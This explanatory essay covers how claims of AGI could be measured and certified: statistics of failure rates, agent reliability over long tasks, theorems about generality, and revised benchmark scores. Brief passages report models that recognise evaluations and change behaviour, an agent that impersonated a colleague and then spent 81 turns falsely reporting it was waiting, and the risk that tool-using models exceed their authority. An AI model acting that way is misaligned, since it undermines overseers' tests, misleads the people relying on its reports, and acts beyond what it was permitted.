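Outsiders see less than METR did, and some of what they see is misleading. Thompson reports that the number of code changes at Anthropic rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, but many small changes may add up to little progress. Tests of public models can instead lead outsiders to underestimate what AI is doing inside a company. Anthropic, for example, says that it deliberately limited the skills in Claude Fable 5.2 that most directly speed up AI development.

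A better sign of whether research has sped up is how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that this amount has been falling three- to sixfold a year. A much steeper fall would suggest faster research, but outsiders could detect it only if companies disclosed the computing power they used. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell from the trend alone whether AI or a larger staff was responsible.

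A company could settle that question by randomly assigning 40 similar research projects, 20 to teams with its newest AI and 20 to teams with last year's model, all with the same computing budget. An outside group would set each project's goal beforehand and record how long the teams took. If the median were 10 days with the new model and 15 with the old one, the new model would have made such projects 50% faster. The company would lose some time on the slower projects, which is probably why few companies would volunteer.

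Faster research still wouldn't show that the AI was superintelligent. Thompson's list includes a small public model that hardly anyone would call an AGI. Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley, had the model solve tasks, judge its own work and then train itself on the best attempts. After two rounds, it beat its original version in 69.9% of comparisons on new research tasks.

### Rediscovering general relativity

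In a test associated with Demis Hassabis, developers would train a model only on early twentieth-century knowledge and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The judges would not need to be cleverer than the system, because they already know the answer and physicists have had a century to confirm it. Einstein provides a rough human baseline, since he worked on the theory for about eight years, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

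The test's difficulty depends heavily on the cut-off date. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight, which became the starting point for general relativity. By 1913 he and Grossmann had published a draft of the theory with much of the right mathematics but the wrong equations. A model trained on texts up to 1906 would have to find the original idea, while one trained on texts up to 1914 would only have to correct the draft.

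Keeping later knowledge out of the training data would also be hard. Scanned books contain modern introductions, and libraries attach descriptions written decades afterwards. The question can also give too much away. "Find a theory in which matter curves space and time" contains a large part of the answer, so the examiners might ask only for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity and explains the oddities in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had measured those in the nineteenth century, so the model could check its theory against them.

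Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data rather than a limit of the method. A success would be much more informative, because it would show that a model can produce a deep new idea without having read it. But it would only match what one exceptional physicist did in one field. For superintelligence, examiners could ask for ten major discoveries from different sciences within weeks, with a separate cut-off for each, though they could still test only for discoveries that people had already made.

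### Checklists

Thompson's checklist avoids relying on a single discovery by including 50 items, such as a major new mathematical proof, a company run by AI and the colonisation of another planet. Thompson defines superintelligence as performance at the level of an expert in practically any field. This standard is lower than most definitions of superintelligence and closer to Expert AGI on the grid of Morris and colleagues.

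Many of the items depend on things other than intelligence. A government could introduce a universal basic income without any AI. Voters could refuse to let even a superintelligent AI govern them. "Faster-than-light travel developed" may be physically impossible, in which case no system will complete the list. Other items need an examiner to fill in the details. "AI-run company reaches US$1B valuation" doesn't specify how many decisions people may still make or who does the valuing.

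The entries also show how hard it is to confirm that a discovery is new. In November 2026 Thompson recorded, under the item "First new discovery", that 48 AI agents had found a likely Maya site in Mexico by searching public laser-scanning data overnight. Mexico's archaeological institute had said it didn't know of the site, but researchers had already mapped it in a 2025 paper, which the agents had missed. Thompson withdrew the entry because the discovery wasn't new, although the site was real and the agents had found it themselves.

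Thompson stopped tracking mathematics in May 2026, six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The list still includes "First major mathematical conjecture resolved", but it has no entry for that proof.

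## Limits that affect both kinds of claim

A benchmark and a condition fixed in advance both test a system on a limited number of tasks, while a claim of AGI covers nearly every cognitive task people do. Someone has to infer how the system would perform on the untested tasks, even if the pass mark was chosen early or the judge is neutral.

### What 300 successes establish

Suppose an examiner draws 300 tasks independently from one large pool, and a system completes them all. It may still fail at some of the others. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The examiner can find the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

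$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 tasks, this gives a rate of about 1%. A system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record, so the examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. One failure in the 300 tasks would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

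The largest safety test set reviewed in the same paper contains 2,100 prompts, which is too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of one harmful answer in 1,000.

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tasks. The first two columns of the table use figures from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems. The last column shows what the highest failure rate not ruled out would mean for a job with 100 steps, if each step were like one of the test tasks.

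| Tasks completed without a failure | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of completing 100 steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 299 | 1% | 37% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 90% |

A system with 299 straight successes looks almost flawless, but the test can't rule out that it would fail at most 100-step jobs.

### From short tasks to long jobs

The 37% figure assumes that steps fail independently and that any failure ruins the job. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 99% success per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps. They treat this only as a baseline, because an agent may correct a mistake, and one mistake may cause others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

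An agent's early errors can cause its later steps to fail, as in one case that Wang and colleagues describe. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

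Researchers also disagree about how to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent faces the same risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completed half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

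Ord withdrew that suggestion in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Two other curves fit the data about equally well, but they differ 20-fold in the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below 99%. Ord notes that much useful work needs 99% reliability, so this difference matters for a claim about jobs.

Even the decline in Ord's title may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent never fails at half of its tasks and has a 50% chance of failing during each hour it works on the others. It would complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall each hour, although it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates across tasks of different lengths can't rule out a risk that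 rises during a task.

Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models. When a task had twice as many steps, the models did worse even on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The number of steps may not be the main cause, since the longer tasks also came with longer lists to read. Either way, an examiner can't assume that a step is as easy in a long job as in a short one. The examiner has to include some month-long jobs to find out whether a system can do a month's work.

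### Tasks from the same pool

The rule of three applies only to tasks from the pool that the examiner sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) had AI models translate plain-language descriptions into SysMLv2, a language for engineering designs. Software checked each attempt and returned the errors, and the output eventually followed the language's rules in all 604 cases. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, but only for similar prompts and the mixture of models it tested.

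The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that observing no failures doesn't establish that a system is reliable across settings.

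People have not agreed on which pool of tasks to sample when testing for AGI. An examiner who weighted tasks by the hours people spend on them would include a great deal of driving and bookkeeping and almost no mathematical research. An examiner who gave every academic subject equal weight would include much more mathematical research and little driving or bookkeeping. Each could reach a sound conclusion from 300 randomly drawn tasks, but their conclusions would apply to different pools.

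### Theorems about generality

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds this dependence into a formal definition. An agent is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as time and computing power. It must also meet nine requirements, including breadth, learning new tasks quickly, and robustness (small changes to a task don't make the agent do much worse). The paper then states seven main theorems.

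| Subject | Assumptions | Stated result |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity | Some agent does better on one task than on another | The same agent can be AGI under one distribution and not under another |
| Fragility | The agent fails at least one task, and the change in distribution exceeds the share of failures allowed | Some change of that size makes the agent fail the breadth requirement |
| Transfer | Practice tasks come independently from one distribution, and scores run from 0 to 1 | The expected gap between practice scores and scores on new tasks has an upper limit |
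| Worst case | The list of tasks is finite | The agent's lowest average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task |
| Robustness | Some permitted change makes the agent do much worse on a share of tasks | The agent fails the robustness requirement |
| Observation | The agent fails at least one task, and any distribution is possible | No rule based on a finite record gives the right verdict for every distribution |
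| Certification | Computers can simulate agents from finite descriptions, and some agents qualify while others don't | No program can correctly certify every agent |

The paper's abstract says that "arbitrarily small" changes can overturn a verdict, but the fragility theorem guarantees this only for changes larger than the share of tasks an agent is allowed to fail. Suppose an agent can do everything except read maps, and the definition allows it to fail 5% of tasks. The agent no longer qualifies if map reading rises from 0% to 6% of the tasks, but it still qualifies if map reading rises only to 3%.

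For $n$ practice tasks, the limit in the transfer theorem is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where $I$ measures how much information the trained agent retains about those particular tasks. If $n$ is 800 and $I$ is 4, the expected gap is at most 0.1. An agent that memorised the tasks would have a much larger $I$, and the limit could exceed 1, which would make it useless. This is a mathematical version of the contamination problem.

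The worst-case theorem shows that requiring success under every distribution is unreasonable. An agent that does 999 tasks perfectly and scores zero on one would average zero under a distribution made up entirely of that one task, and people would fail by this standard too.

Two of the proofs have gaps. The robustness proof works only if the definition allows no failures. If the definition allows 5%, an agent that does worse on 2% of tasks after rewording still meets the requirement. The observation proof compares a distribution that has no failures with one that has more than the allowed share, and a large sample would usually distinguish them. Its conclusion still holds for close cases, because any fixed sample size is too small to distinguish some failure rates just below the limit from others just above it.

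Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without a stated distribution are "not false but undefined". That standard is reasonable for a contract or a law, where two sides may have a reason to choose different distributions, but it is too strict for conversation. People call someone a good cook without specifying a distribution of meals and usually understand each other. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence specifies a distribution, although nobody can calculate the resulting score.

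### Rice's theorem

The certification result relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how someone wrote its code. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for any such property, no program can correctly decide whether every possible program has it. For AGI, the argument goes as follows:

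1. Suppose a program called Certifier could examine any program and correctly determine whether it was AGI.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program, Q, that first runs P and, if P finishes, behaves exactly like some known AGI.
3. If P finishes, Q is AGI. If P runs forever, Q never responds to anything, so it isn't.
4. Certifier's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P, so Certifier can't exist.

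People can still gather good evidence about one system, because Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, including ones like Q that somebody built to defeat it. Many individual programs are easy to judge. Anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can tell that it is not AGI. Examiners of Astra need a verdict only on Astra, and they can accept a small risk of error. Banks test their software in the same way, although the theorem applies to that software too.

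The theorem may not apply to agents with limited budgets, the kind Majumdar defines. The proof requires that P have no time limit. If Q has an hour to complete each task, an examiner can run it for an hour and see whether it responds. If the list of tasks is finite, the examiner could in principle test Q on all of them, though this might take far too long.

Majumdar also argues that an AI can't improve itself by a process that depends on certifying its own generality. This rules out a self-check that gives the right answer for every possible agent. An AI could still test its successor on 3,000 tasks and keep it if it did better, without proving that either version was general.

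### Which system the claim is about

Srivastava points out that evaluations usually describe a model, while people deploy a "configured system", meaning the model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. In the SysMLv2 study, only 51% of the 604 cases followed the rules on the first attempt, before the checking software returned any errors. Someone could therefore truthfully report 51% or 100% for the same models, depending on whether they counted attempts made after that feedback. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score similarly depended on its harness.

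| Subject of the claim | What the claimant should specify |
|---|---|
| A model | Its version, instructions and reasoning setting |
| A model with tools | The above, plus its tools, memory, permissions and spending limit |
| A team of agents | The above for each agent, plus how many there are and what assigns their work |
| A team with human help | All of the above, plus what people did and who chose the goals |

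A model's success without tools is some evidence of how it will perform with them. But Srivastava warns that a model that behaves acceptably by itself may exceed its authority once it is given tools and exposed to untrusted information.

Updates create a similar problem. Srivastava proposes that every piece of evidence should have an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If a developer gave an assistant a new payment tool, its earlier payment tests would no longer count, but its translation tests might still count. Replacing the model would invalidate much more of the evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether this method leads to better decisions.

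*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI. For example, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse them, and a fourth could assign the work and write the report. The paper warns that patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival". It could also arrive suddenly if someone introduced better software for dividing up tasks, even though no agent had changed. An examiner who certified agents one at a time would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues would look instead for groups that, across a wide range of subjects, routinely solve problems no member can solve alone.

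Tomašev and colleagues accept that human help could make a claim of AGI trivial, since people working with AI can already do most things people can do. They care about the scope of that help. Suppose two teams each complete 95 of 100 tasks. In the first, the agents set the goals and ask a person only to carry parcels and sign for deliveries. In the second, a person sets the goals each morning and repairs the plan each afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues would count the first team as AGI "in a weaker sense". The second is closer to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, in which staff moved agents between problems.

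### What outsiders can repeat

Outsiders often can't test the system a company is talking about. When OpenAI released Astra, a successor called GPT-6.1 already existed, according to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company could claim that an unreleased model was AGI, and outsiders couldn't confirm or refute this without the company's cooperation. Even when a result is public, such as a mathematical proof, the evidence of how much people helped the system may be in private logs.

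Published scores can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post:

| Score | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

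If a contract had required a hallucination rate below 3%, Astra would have failed, passed and failed again within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the saved version of the model, the software around it and the run. The company said it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who works on benchmarks, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what had changed. Some of the revisions helped Anthropic's models, so they didn't all serve OpenAI's marketing.

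GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test was revised from 5.5% to 11.5% because OpenAI had used a level of reasoning that it didn't sell to customers. The higher figure may be accurate, but an outsider with an ordinary account couldn't reproduce it.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of a change might be noise. With 500 questions, chance could easily move a 4.2% result by nearly two percentage points in either direction, while with 50,000 it would usually move the result by less than a fifth of a point.

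Cost is another obstacle. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $342 per game. At that price, the 2,995 trials needed to establish a failure rate below 0.1% would cost about $1 million, excluding payments to human participants. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. The same trials could therefore cost about $16,000 or less in three years, but people usually want to check a claim of AGI sooner than that.

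A developer that wanted outsiders to check its claim could give an examiner a frozen copy of the system, the complete logs including failed runs, and enough computing power to repeat the main tests. The examiner wouldn't have to publish the model or its secrets, but would still depend on the developer for access, which is one reason to set the terms of access beforehand in a contract or law.

### Declaring too early and too late

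No finite test can eliminate both false and missed declarations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a declaration can move company valuations, hasten or delay regulation, and change public research priorities. How much evidence to require therefore depends on how harmful a false declaration would be compared with a missed one.

Let $C_{\text{early}}$ be the cost of declaring AGI when the system falls short, and $C_{\text{late}}$ the cost of failing to declare it when the system qualifies. If $q$ is the probability that the system qualifies, declaring has the lower expected cost when

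$$q > \frac{C_{\text{early}}}{C_{\text{early}} + C_{\text{late}}}$$

If a premature declaration would wrongly deprive a business partner of rights worth $900 million, and a late one would cost the developer $100 million, the contract should require a 90% probability that the declaration is correct. If a safety rule would impose $10 million of unnecessary testing on a harmless system, but missing a dangerous one would cause $990 million of damage, the rule should apply once the probability of danger reaches 1%.

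A forecaster doesn't have to choose a threshold, because they can publish the probability. But someone must eventually answer yes or no, and if a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The formula is less helpful when a mistake could kill people, because it requires measuring the harm from each mistake in the same units. Srivastava would not put a price on such harms and would allow an outright prohibition instead.

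The costs also affect how to read a test result. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI control programs, distinguishes the failure rate people will tolerate from how confident they want to be that a system meets it. Suppose a contract, a forecasting question and a safety rule all define AGI as the ability to complete at least 90% of a pool of tasks, and an examiner draws 300 of those tasks at random.

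| Use | Rule for reading the result | Tasks the system must complete |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Declare AGI only if a system below 90% would have at most a 5% chance of scoring this well | 279 (93%) |
| Forecasting question | Settle as "yes" if the score is at least 90% | 270 (90%) |
| Safety rule | Apply the rule unless a system at 90% would have at most a 5% chance of scoring this badly | 261 (87%) |

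A system that completed 275 tasks would not be AGI under the contract, but it would settle the forecast as "yes" and the safety rule would apply to it. These results are consistent because the burden of proof is on whoever says the system qualifies under the contract, but on whoever says it doesn't under the safety rule. With a test of 3,000 tasks, the contract and safety thresholds would be closer together, at about 91% and 89%.

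Repeated testing can defeat both rules. A system just below the 90% standard has up to a 5% chance of passing the contract's test by luck. If its developer could try 20 times with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one pass would be as high as 64%. A developer trying to escape the safety rule could keep testing until the system had a bad run. Both documents should set the number of attempts in advance and require the examiner to combine all the results.
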